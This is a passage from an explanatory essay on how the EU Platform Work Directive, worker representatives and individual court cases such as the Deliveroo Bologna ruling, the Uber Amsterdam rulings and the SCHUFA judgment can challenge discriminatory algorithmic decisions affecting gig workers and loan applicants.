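Most of these tools rely on an outsider to find the pattern. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024 for people who work through apps, gives workers themselves a role. Its provisions include information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a right to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and give workers a private channel to communicate. Couriers who never meet could use it to compare their pay and suspensions.

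Under Article 10 of the Directive, a platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, and the representatives must be involved. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or switching it off. No such duty applied in the lending example. Representatives also receive the platform's impact assessment under the GDPR and can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it is one of the larger ones.

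Representatives can find problems that a review of one person's case can miss. In 2020, trade unions won a suit in Bologna, Italy, against Deliveroo, whose software gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed earlier ones. The unions challenged the rule itself, which treated all absences alike, including those due to illness or a strike. A reviewer who checked one rider's score would have found it correct, because the rider had missed the shift.

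Consultation can also reveal harm that involves no adverse decision. Simet and Bacciarelli, drawing on Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, report that drivers accepted unsafe rides because they feared that refusing would lower their ratings. Drivers who keep accepting such rides have no decision to contest, but a representative could raise the problem for all of them.

The Directive has its own weaknesses. A platform can consult representatives and then ignore them, and many app workers have no representatives. There is also almost no practice to judge it by yet. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, but Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország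 tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't even published a draft. A courier in Berlin generally can't invoke the Directive against a private company until Germany passes a law.

### Can one person's case change the system?

Defenders of individual rights can answer much of this by pointing out that one case can change the rules for everyone. A single refused loan led to the SCHUFA judgment, and Germany then barred credit agencies from using people's sex or address in their scores. That protects southerners who have never heard of Article 22. But it doesn't guarantee them equal error rates, because other data can give a model much the same information.

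Individual drivers also put pressure on Uber well before the large fine. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber failed to comply with the April 2023 ruling on dismissed drivers. In October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The ruling also established that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions, which helps any driver who asks. But Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps drivers obtain their data, had brought the case, and few suspended drivers could have spent years in court on their own.

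A case is most likely to help other people if it exposes a rule or design that affects many of them. A case about a previous tenant's phone bill may correct only one file. Who brings the cases also matters. If northerners complain more readily, courts will hear more about the faults that affect them, and the precedents will tend to correct those faults first.

An association could change this by helping southerners make access requests, as WIE International has tried to do for drivers. But it would still know only about the people who came to it. To calculate the three-to-one ratio, it would need the results for all 20,000 applicants. Only the lender has those, so a regulator or court would have to order the lender to disclose them.
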